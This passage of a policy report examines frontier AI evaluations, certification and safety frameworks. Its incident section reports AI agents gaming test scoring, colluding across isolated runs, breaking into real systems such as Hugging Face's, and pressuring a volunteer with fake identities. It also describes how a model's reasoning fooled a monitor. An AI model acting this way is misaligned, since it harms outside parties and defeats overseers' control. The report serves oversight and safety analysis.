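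Time is often the tightest limit. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a British evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. UK AISI estimated in 2024 that automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Tests with more manual effort and some expert red-teaming take another one to two weeks, and a full investigation takes several weeks. An evaluator with less than a week can therefore do little more than run automated tests, which UK AISI says don't support strong claims by themselves.

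UK AISI saves time by designing its experiments and drafting its report before the model arrives. It also starts with quick tests and runs slower ones only if the results are concerning or surprising. This is a reasonable use of scarce experts, but if the quick tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody will run the slower tests that might have found it. UK AISI described the reliability of the quick tests as an open scientific question. It also thought the science was too immature for an outside evaluator to certify a model as safe.

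With wider access, an evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and the developer's employees must spend time supporting the tests. In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues write that companies can manage most of these problems with measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts and a staff member who coordinates the evaluation. That summer, it became clear that giving evaluators a model without its safeguards could also endanger people not involved in the test.

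### When the test does the damage

Product testers assume that the test is harmless. When the hiring company feeds its model trick CVs, no applicant loses a job, and a chatbot's insult reaches only the tester who provoked it. But in a cyber capability test, evaluators give a model tools, switch off its safeguards and tell it to attack a target. If the barrier around the test network fails, the model can attack real systems.

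In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that some of those may have no solution. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their results.

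OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most internal coding agents, but it didn't do so in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. A team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant those findings were. A better barrier and a clearer rule about whom to tell would have helped.

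METR's investigation also shows the value of time. OpenAI first invited two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research to its offices for two days. After they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The investigators saw about 1,300 transcripts and used AI to analyse most of them because each was extremely long. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR admits that it considered whether its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

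OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Red teams have long kept logs, and without logs of what the models did, Anthropic might never have found the incidents. But logs can't prevent harm if nobody reads them until months later.

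All four incidents took place in test environments built by the same outside partner. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but the environments were connected by mistake. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic considers the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, although it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode.

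In July, Anthropic had described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence against this, and reckless in pursuing their tasks. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. While measuring whether its models could carry out an attack, the company learned by accident how they behave when a test goes wrong.

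UK AISI also had an incident that month. Unlike Anthropic's partner, it had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities it had created to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

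The behaviour began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, and UK AISI's general security monitoring detected the behaviour on 28 July. Staff then contained it within about an hour. UK AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI (2026) disclosed another case that August, in which one of its models exploited a real website during a test by the security firm Irregular. Again, someone had left the test connected to the internet by mistake, and the site had the same name as the fictional target.

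### Safer tests and what they cost

After these incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the rules the company now follows and asks partners to accept. Cyber tests should have no internet access by default, and evaluators should check this before each test. Before the real test, they should also have the model try to break out of the test environment under close supervision, ideally with that environment inside a second one. UK AISI likewise now requires staff to justify internet access.

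Other changes concern the model's instructions and tasks. Anthropic wants prompts to list the permitted targets and to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In Anthropic's own incidents the models did have access, so the second wording was false and may have given them a reason to believe that real systems were simulated. Anthropic and UK AISI now check that tasks can be solved. OpenAI is training its models to report a broken task or stop, which would also be useful outside tests.

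Anthropic and UK AISI are also adding monitoring during tests, as OpenAI did after the break-in. Anthropic's new system can block an action before it takes effect, end the run and alert a person. In retrospective checks, it reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Evaluators therefore need at least one safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's account of what it is doing.

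Anthropic has also added tests based on the incidents, including a misconfigured challenge with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts at a simulated version of its incident, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement is encouraging, but Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real systems because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

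The new precautions can make a capability test less realistic, because a real attacker has internet access and no monitor to stop the attempt. If a model fails without internet access, or a monitor stops it partway for exceeding the test's limits, evaluators have weaker evidence that it couldn't have succeeded. UK AISI hopes to keep tests more realistic with network controls that allow some connections and block others. Evaluators can also supply the tools an attacker would download, but they have to guess which ones a capable model would choose.

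## What does an ISO-style management system add at a frontier developer?

Better test design would not have prevented everything that went wrong in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's staff failed to pass on the significance of their May findings, and UK AISI was slow to reconsider open internet access. A management system is supposed to prevent such failures, and a company can pay an outside auditor to certify that its system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001.

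### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

India has adopted the standard word for word, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Suppose a frontier developer applies the standard to its work on biological risk. The developer first writes down the scope, meaning which of its activities the system covers. Senior managers then set a policy, assign responsibilities, and set risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. For example, they might decide that no model on general release may give a novice significant help with a known pathogen.

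Staff next assess each risk against these criteria. They consider its consequences for the company, individuals and societies, and its realistic likelihood "where applicable". They then choose controls to reduce the risks and check their choices against the 38 controls listed in an annex, in case they have missed any that are necessary. They can add their own controls or leave out some of the 38, but they must justify each inclusion and exclusion in a statement of applicability. A designated manager has to approve the plan and accept the residual risk.

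None of the 38 controls is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Under the closest one, the company documents how it verifies and validates a system and the criteria it uses. A developer could meet this control with a large uplift trial or a short multiple-choice quiz. The standard requires monitoring methods that produce valid results, but it gives no way to judge whether a test for bioweapons risk is valid. Another control requires a company to keep event logs at least while a system is in use. The company decides whether to keep them during tests, although Anthropic found its own break-ins by searching its test records.

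The rest of the standard covers checking and correcting. The company audits itself at planned intervals, and senior managers review the results. When something goes wrong, staff must deal with it, look for the cause, find out whether similar problems exist elsewhere and later check that the fix worked. If OpenAI had handled its May findings this way, it would have had to check whether other test environments had the same fault. The company must also reassess risks when it makes or proposes significant changes, a step that UK AISI took too late.

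These routines suit a frontier developer as well as they suit the hiring company. But the developer sets its own risk criteria, so two developers could both conform while accepting very different risks. The Bureau of Indian Standards also reproduces the instruction to determine risks according to a system's intended use and setting, both of which are hard to specify for a general-purpose model.

### What a certifier checks

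ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) sets the rules for certifiers. It adds to an older standard for certifiers of all kinds of management system. India's accreditation board, NABCB, which checks the certifiers, sets out the requirements of both standards in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

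Certification starts with a two-stage audit. In the first stage, auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff, watch processes and examine records to see whether the company follows its own policies. The certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major failures before granting a certificate, but an acceptable plan to correct minor ones is enough. Someone other than the auditors decides whether to grant the certificate. It lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a full recertification audit in the third.

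At the developer in the example, an auditor might choose to examine the biological tests for its latest model. The auditor could check that the right team ran them on time, a manager reviewed the results and somebody recorded the release decision. These checks are useful because a skipped test provides no protection. But the auditor could confirm all of this without learning whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do.

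Auditors also see only a sample of the evidence, and their report must include a disclaimer saying so. Suppose a developer has 200 test records, ten of which lack the required approval. An auditor who checks 15 at random has a 45% chance of seeing none of the ten. If only one record lacks approval, the chance of missing it is 92.5%. Auditors can improve these odds by concentrating on the riskiest records. Still, sampling is better at finding repeated lapses than isolated ones, and a single lapse could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

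Auditors may also lack the knowledge to question a test of a frontier model. ISO/IEC's rules require each auditor to have at least 24 hours of relevant training and four years' work in information technology or data protection. They also require at least one year of AI-related work, which can count toward the four. The audit team must know about impact assessment, data quality, bias and, where relevant, security. The certifier must also define what other expertise a particular client needs, so it could bring in a virologist as a technical adviser. But the rules give language processing and fraud detection as examples of technical areas, and don't mention weapons or elicitation.

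The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier can't advise its clients on AI, security, data protection or risk management, and can't carry out their internal audits. Before the audit, the client must say which relevant information it wants to withhold as confidential. If the certifier can't audit the system adequately without that information, the audit can't go ahead until the two sides agree on access. Many outside evaluators of models have weaker arrangements, and often have to work with whatever the developer gives them. However, the certifier is paid by the client and decides what counts as adequate.

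A certificate therefore shows that auditors found a working process within a stated scope, but it doesn't establish that any particular model is safe. Under the rules, each certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products, processes or services. NABCB's checklist also includes a ban on implying that the certifier has approved a product, and a note that this kind of audit is not an audit of legal compliance.

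### What developers' certificates cover

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier labs to have one. Schellman Compliance, a certifier accredited by the US-based ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate. ISO and IEC published their special rules for certifiers of AI management systems six months after the announcement, so Schellman could not have applied the final version in its audit.

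In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that the certificate builds on its earlier safety work, including its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic didn't say that Schellman had checked the policy's dangerous-capability tests, though readers could get that impression. The announcement didn't give the certificate's scope, but Anthropic published the certificate on its Trust Center. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), a public record created or renewed that October, describes the standard but doesn't give the scope either.

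Anthropic's other public statements give only indirect evidence on this question. An Anthropic help page lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the developer API. In its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists certification as the last of nine techniques for assessing risks, after threat modelling, red-teaming and outside evaluations. Anthropic describes its frameworks for catastrophic risk separately.

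The capability tests arguably should be in scope. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If the system is Claude, those risks presumably include Claude helping someone make a biological weapon. But a scope based on commercial products could easily leave out models that only employees use, such as the one Anthropic's researchers were relying on in August 2026.

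An outsider who wants to know whether auditors looked at a developer's biological test could start with the exact wording of the certification's scope. NABCB's checklist requires certifiers to disclose a client's scope on request, with exceptions for reasons such as security. The outsider would next need the statement of applicability, since a developer could include model testing in the scope but choose weak controls for it. Only the auditors' plan and report would show whether they had looked at the test.

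Anthropic's record shows that a certified management system can miss the kind of operating fault it should catch. Anthropic had held the certificate for about a year when it published the February 2026 verdict, which it later downgraded because bioweapon filters were missing from contractors' chats. Those chats may have been outside the audit's scope, or the auditors may have sampled something else. Either way, customers could not have concluded from the certificate that the filters were on everywhere.

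Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is more specific about where to look, referring customers to its certificate, also from Schellman, for a list of the services it covers. The list would be less useful for finding out whether auditors had examined Amazon's uplift trial, since a trial on an unreleased model is not a cloud service.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions ISO/IEC 42001 only as one of several influences on how the company reduces frontier risks. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months and to draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow the EU's code of practice. The framework gives certification a much larger role in information security.

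### Protecting model weights

ISO 27001 is the information-security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, with a similar cycle of risk assessment, controls and audits. A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's examination of a company's controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

OpenAI has an ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 Type II audits, and its security programme covers model weights. It encrypts the weights of unreleased models, logs access to them, and requires more than one person's approval. It also screens employees and contractors, and hires outsiders to attack its systems. Anthropic also protects its models with two-person controls and checks on each user's access.

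These controls directly address a frontier risk, the theft of model weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's filters and monitoring. An auditor can also check these controls without knowing any virology. For example, the auditor can list everyone who opened the weights in March and check that a second person approved each case. This is much the same work as checking who opened a bank's customer records, so security certification carries over better than ISO/IEC 42001 does.

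The scope of an assessment matters here too. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* (2026), a reseller's document about a Texas security programme, describes customers' requests to Claude as running inside an environment that has had a SOC 2 Type II assessment. That is useful to a hospital that sends patient records to Claude, but someone worried about stolen weights would also need to know about the computers Anthropic uses to train new models and every other place that holds a copy of the weights.

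A certificate also doesn't show that a company could keep out a foreign intelligence service. ISO 27001 and its AI counterpart let the company decide which risks to accept. Testers hired to attack a company's systems usually have a few weeks and must obey the law, whereas a state can spend years, bribe or threaten employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and use software flaws that nobody else knows about. For this reason, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) describes five levels of security. The highest is for defences against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and a company could pass every ISO 27001 audit without coming close to it.

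Certification is still worthwhile against weaker attackers, who are far more numerous. It may also be a first step towards stronger security, since a company that doesn't know who has access to its weights has little chance of stopping a spy.

### Results of certification in other fields

Certification in older industries provides some evidence on whether management systems change outcomes. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel) studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. It used government injury data to compare certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones. Workplaces that sought certification already tended to be safer. After certification, their injuries and illnesses also fell by roughly a fifth relative to the comparison group.

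A buyer who compared injury rates at certified and uncertified workplaces would confuse these two effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that uncertified factories have 10 injuries a year and that factories about to seek certification have 8. If certification cuts injuries by 20%, the certified factories end up with 6.4, which is 36% fewer than the uncertified ones, but certification caused less than half of that difference. The certificate is therefore a good guide for choosing a safe supplier, but it is less useful for estimating how much a factory would gain by getting certified.

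Research on ISO 14001, the environmental standard, is less encouraging. For *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) interviewed people at nine certified organisations in Canada. He found that they often kept up the documents for the auditors while much of the daily work went on separately. Nine cases can't show how common this is, but they show that organisations can get certified without fully adopting the system.

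In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared ISO 14001-certified facilities according to how well they had put the standard into practice. Facilities that had done it well had better environmental performance than those that had done it badly. The comparison doesn't prove that implementation caused the difference, because good managers may both implement standards properly and pollute less for other reasons. It does mean that a buyer should look for evidence of daily use as well as the certificate.

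Using the system between audits therefore seems to be the most important condition for better results. The type of harm probably matters too. A factory with 10 injuries a year finds out fairly soon whether its new safety routine works, but a frontier developer has no comparable count of catastrophes to reduce. The 20% reduction in injuries is therefore weak evidence about frontier risk, though it is decent evidence that management systems can change behaviour.

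Developers could instead track smaller failures, such as how many test environments had unintended internet access, how long staff took to respond to serious alerts, and how often a model went into internal use before its tests were complete. These figures would be closer to injury counts than the numbers of policies written or training courses completed are. Managers would have to protect people who report failures, because the number of recorded failures would also fall if employees stopped reporting them.

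### An internal auditor who reports to the board

Certifiers visit yearly, but the industry releases a major model about every 110 days, according to a figure cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025). At that rate, a company would release three models between visits. The paper proposes a permanent team that checks the company's own controls, as banks and listed companies already have. Gomez and colleagues did not test this proposal at a developer, but they found little evidence that existing outside checks covered whether developers follow their own frontier safety frameworks.

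ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, but the company only has to report the results to "relevant managers". If the head of safety runs the capability tests and also receives the audit of them, an embarrassing finding might not reach anyone else. Under the proposal, a chief audit executive leads the internal audit team and reports directly to the board. The board approves the yearly audit plan, receives the findings and can check whether managers have acted on them.

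The audit plan starts from the company's largest risks. Gomez and colleagues give the example of outsiders using a model for a catastrophic cyberattack. Auditors trace how the attack could happen and mark the points where a control should stop it, each of which is a candidate for an audit. These points include the test for the model's ability to help with such an attack, the filter for dangerous answers, the monitoring for misuse, the response team and the decision to release the model.

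The sample plan allots 100 days of audit work to the cyber capability tests in the first quarter, 100 to the filters in the second and 80 to incident response in the third. The total, 280 days, is a little more than one person's working year. A full plan would need more people, and engineers and testers would have to spend time answering the auditors' questions. Even so, the auditors' own time is a small cost for a company that trains frontier models.

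In the audit of the cyber tests, the team would read the test methods and the criteria for raising an alarm, then examine completed tests and performance data and interview the evaluators. Auditors would first judge whether the tests are well designed, then whether staff carry them out as designed. Judging the design goes further than checking whether a test took place, so it could address the validity test as well as the form test. But judging the design also requires auditors who understand elicitation, who are scarce.

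The proposal covers the model, the systems around it and the company's decisions. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because users keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Findings about who may approve a release last longer and are easier to obtain, but they can be misleading on their own. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, so an audit of its policies alone might have been reassuring, even though the company had left known software flaws unpatched.

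It is harder to make employees independent auditors than a certifier, since the company pays their salaries and they may have friends in the teams they audit. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping auditors organisationally separate from product and safety teams and making sure they don't gain from a model's release. Anyone who helped design a control should wait before auditing it. The board also has to be willing to act. If the founders dominate the board, letting auditors report directly to it may add little.

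Hiring an outside firm to do all internal audit would look more independent, but the company would have to share its most sensitive information more widely or restrict what the auditors see. The outside auditors would also know less about how its teams really work. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which an internal head of audit controls the plan and brings in specialists for particular audits. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 but did most of it in-house by 2024.

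Yearly audits may be enough for slow-moving matters such as the board's duties. For the fastest-changing risks, the proposal allows repeat audits within the year, continuous automated checks, and quick reviews that take six to eight weeks, for example after a near miss or a release without the required approval. Even a six-week review would be too slow to stop a model that is already causing damage, so these reviews can't replace live monitoring. If audits are too frequent, testers will spend their time preparing for them instead of testing.

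Auditors also need interviews and incident records to learn what people do, because policies and organisation charts show only what the company intends. They need technical evidence, such as logs and raw results, to judge the capability tests or the security of the weights. They could examine the most sensitive material in a secure room, for a limited time and with their activity recorded. OpenAI gave Apollo Research limited access of this kind to the private reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini. If a company refuses such access, its auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance, and explain which conclusions the missing evidence affects.

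## What do frontier safety frameworks take from older risk management?

Internal auditors check a company's conduct against its own rules. At a frontier developer, most of the rules on catastrophic risk are in its frontier safety framework. Some companies cite older risk management standards in their frameworks, and others follow older methods without citing anything. Citing a standard is easy, so it is more useful to ask whether the standard changes what the company does.

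### What the older standards ask for

ISO 31000 is the general international standard on risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI. A company that follows them first decides which risks it would accept. It then identifies its risks, analyses how severe and likely they are, compares them with what it would accept, and treats those that are too large.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as harms. A frontier developer could therefore list a rival releasing first as a risk alongside a user making a pathogen. In their paper on open problems, Ziosi and colleagues keep ISO 31000's general structure but prioritize ISO/IEC Guide 51 for content, because the guide is about protecting people's lives and physical safety.

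The US counterpart, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, used these functions to compare several AI frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, and found a lot of overlap. NIST took international standards into account when it wrote its framework and has made further alignment with them a priority. A company that cites both ISO and NIST is therefore probably not drawing on two independent sources.

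### Standards cited and procedures used

In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI writes that ISO 42001 and the NIST framework inform its approach to frontier risks, but the rest of the document doesn't depend on that statement. OpenAI's tiers for cyber risk, for example, are its own. A Tier 1 model helps about as much as public resources do, or gives material technical help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves such criteria to the company, so OpenAI can't have taken these thresholds from it.

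Some of OpenAI's routines resemble those of a management system. Staff look for the root cause of a safety incident, and the company publishes its reasons for any material change to its framework within 30 days. But OpenAI designed the framework to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice, so these routines may come from them. By contrast, ISO 27001, under which OpenAI is certified, gives the company a procedure as well as a citation.

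Google DeepMind lists several influences on its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026): the UK government's 2023 practices, METR's work, documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It lists no ISO or NIST standard. Yet Google's process has five steps familiar to risk managers: risk identification, inherent risk assessment, risk mitigation, residual risk assessment and a decision on whether to accept the risk.

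In fields such as banking, inherent risk normally means the risk before safeguards, which depends on both severity and likelihood. Google keeps the term but assesses inherent risk mainly by testing what the model can do rather than by estimating the risk itself. It tests the model against "critical capability levels" and, since April 2026, against lower "tracked" levels for less severe harm. If the model reaches none of them, Google deems the risk acceptable.

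Google's residual risk assessment is closer to the original. Staff consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, and how frequent and severe similar events have been. They also consider which capabilities other public models already offer, which is the moving baseline discussed earlier. For misuse, Google requires this judgement on safeguards only before outside release, not before internal use or further development.

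Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026 refers to RAND's security levels and requires the company's Risk Reports to explain whether a model's benefits justify the remaining risk. The policy also includes a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures. Anthropic limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which makes it a conventional compliance audit. A separate expert review of the Risk Reports is supposed to cover the substance.

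The table compares nine companies. For the last six, it relies mainly on excerpts that METR published in December 2025. These cover procedures and thresholds, so a company may cite standards in passages METR didn't excerpt. Meta and xAI have since updated their frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

| Company | Older standards or methods | What the company uses them for | New for frontier AI |
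|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ISO 27001; RAND security levels | 2024 security plans; recommended protection for weights | Capability thresholds and Risk Reports |
| OpenAI | ISO 42001 and NIST; ISO 27001 family and SOC 2 | General influence; security programme and audits | Its own risk tiers |
| Google DeepMind | Inherent risk, residual risk and risk acceptance; RAND security levels | Order of the assessment; baseline for protecting weights | Critical and tracked capability levels |
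| Meta | Threat scenarios and three risk levels | Deciding whether to release a model, hold it back or stop development | A test of whether the model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe |
| Microsoft | Four risk levels, from low to critical | Choosing safeguards and deciding on deployment | Levels based on how much the model helps people of different skill |
| Amazon | Security controls, accountability and policy updates | Protecting weights and overseeing the policy | Thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research |
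| xAI | Numerical risk limits | Managing misuse and loss of control | Limits based on AI benchmarks |
| NVIDIA | Assessment by intended use | Sorting models into risk categories | Categories for cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation |
| Cohere | Familiar harms, such as discrimination and insecure code | Deciding what to guard against | No capability thresholds |

Meta ties each level of a familiar three-level risk scale to a decision about the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Meta may release a "moderate" model, must hold back a "high" one, and stops developing a "critical" one. The scale is old, but Meta had to invent the criterion for "critical", which a model meets if it can uniquely enable at least one complete catastrophic scenario. The word "uniquely" could exclude many models, since a determined attacker can often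 find another way to do what the model helps with.

### Separate documents for the law

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two frameworks, one voluntary and one for legal compliance. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, AI sabotage and loss of control, and sets out capability tiers, protections for model weights and incident response. Anthropic says much of it evolved from existing practices. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what it considers best practice. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework.

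The companies have a reasonable case for keeping separate legal and voluntary documents, because the two define the danger differently. OpenAI's legal framework covers foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would meet OpenAI's legal definition but might not count as catastrophic under Anthropic's. With a single document, a company might have to apply its most demanding safeguards to both levels of harm or write vaguer rules.

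A researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, disagrees. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the researcher tentatively welcomes Google's apparent decision to keep a single framework and repeats GovAI's earlier argument that separate frameworks were unnecessary. Having two documents makes it harder for outsiders to tell which promises bind the company. Anthropic praised the California law for ensuring that companies can't quietly abandon the practices it covers. But the law doesn't protect promises that appear only in the voluntary policy, which is where the most ambitious ones are most likely to be.

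### Companies that extended what they had

NVIDIA and Cohere stayed closer to the older processes, and both include discrimination in their frontier policies. NVIDIA also lists weapons and cyberattacks, and bases its risk categories on a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy. Cohere also lists malware, child sexual exploitation and insecure code. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks, but not in these two. NVIDIA did set conditions for halting development, but Cohere set none for halting development or deployment.

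IBM went further in this direction by summarising its existing AI governance. According to METR's list, Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, and six other signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral, had published none.

Extending existing governance makes sense for a company whose models are well behind the frontier. A business that sells models for summarising invoices would gain little from writing a policy on novel pathogens. But a company needs some evidence about capability to know that its models are well behind the frontier, and a process organised around intended use may never produce any. NVIDIA's approach would work well for a model that only steers a vehicle, because a dangerous ability in chemistry would be very surprising there. It is less reassuring for a general model, because users can ignore what the developer intended.

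A company could close much of this gap without a full framework. Google compares new versions of its models with earlier ones by size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and only runs a full assessment if the differences matter. It may use the same check on models that aren't at the frontier. IBM or Cohere could do something similar by comparing each new model with others already tested for dangerous capabilities. If the new model were clearly weaker, the older governance would probably be enough. The company would need to repeat the check, because it could move closer to the frontier by fine-tuning a stronger model it downloaded.

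### What each side lacks

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led memo, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and related standards. It dates from October 2025, so it covers earlier versions of several frameworks.

The companies had several useful practices that the standards lacked. They named the catastrophic risks they would look for and set capability levels that would trigger further action. A company could follow ISO 31000 perfectly and still not know that it needs to test a language model's virology skills. Some companies had channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 don't explicitly address. Some also provided for outside testing of their models, which is rare in risk management standards.

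Companies can also change their frameworks much faster than standards bodies can change standards. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and reviews at the IEC, its partner for electrical and electronic standards, can take three to twelve years. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Revising often lets a company respond to new evidence, but it also makes it easier to drop an inconvenient promise. Standards change slowly partly because many organisations have to agree, so no single company can weaken one when it wants to release a product.

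The standards were stronger than the frameworks on the reasons behind a decision. Under the standards, an organisation should define risk, justify its criteria and show how a test result relates to severity and likelihood. The frameworks often left all three implicit. The memo recommends making risk levels consistent enough to compare across types of harm, which is difficult, as OpenAI's tiers show. A Tier 2 cyber model helps small groups expand their attacks, and a Tier 2 biological model helps novices create known threats. The descriptions don't establish that the two are equally dangerous, so a manager with money for only one set of safeguards couldn't use the tier numbers to choose between them.

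The standards also have clearer rules for management. They make top managers responsible for risk and a separate body responsible for overseeing those managers. They stress that the people in charge need enough staff and money, which most of the companies left vague or didn't mention. Anthropic's current policy addresses this by making its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for ensuring the work has enough resources. The memo found little guidance on adapting these roles to different companies. For example, frontier AI is Anthropic's main product and can occupy its whole board, whereas Google's board also oversees an advertising business.

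Many of these strengths could be combined. A developer could keep its virology test and threshold, and add a written reason for putting the threshold there. Before anyone sees the result, it could also state which decisions are possible, as the memo recommends. Neither addition requires new science, but linking a score to the probability of harm does. The standards can only establish that the developer needs such a link.

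### How twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", which is the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice from any of the frameworks on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% for its board and 20% for its tests, and another scores the reverse. If the criteria have equal weight, each company gets 50% overall, but the peer ceiling is 80%. For the twelve real frameworks, the peer ceiling was 54%.

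| Part of risk management | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment, meaning safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identification | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The ceiling is good evidence against a company's claim that a practice is impossible, because at least one competitor has already promised to do it. It is weaker evidence that one company could adopt every practice at once, since some may suit only certain corporate structures.

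Many of the criteria rely on two paired measurements. A key risk indicator estimates how dangerous a model is, and a key control indicator estimates how well the safeguards work. If the first reaches a set level, the second must reach a matching level. The company should derive both levels from its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept.

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 0.1% chance per year that its model enables a biological attack. It has a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and believes that once a model scores 60%, 200 would-be attackers a year would each have a 0.1% chance of succeeding with its help. These numbers are invented. Without safeguards, the expected number of successful attacks would be

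200 × 0.001 = 0.2 per year.

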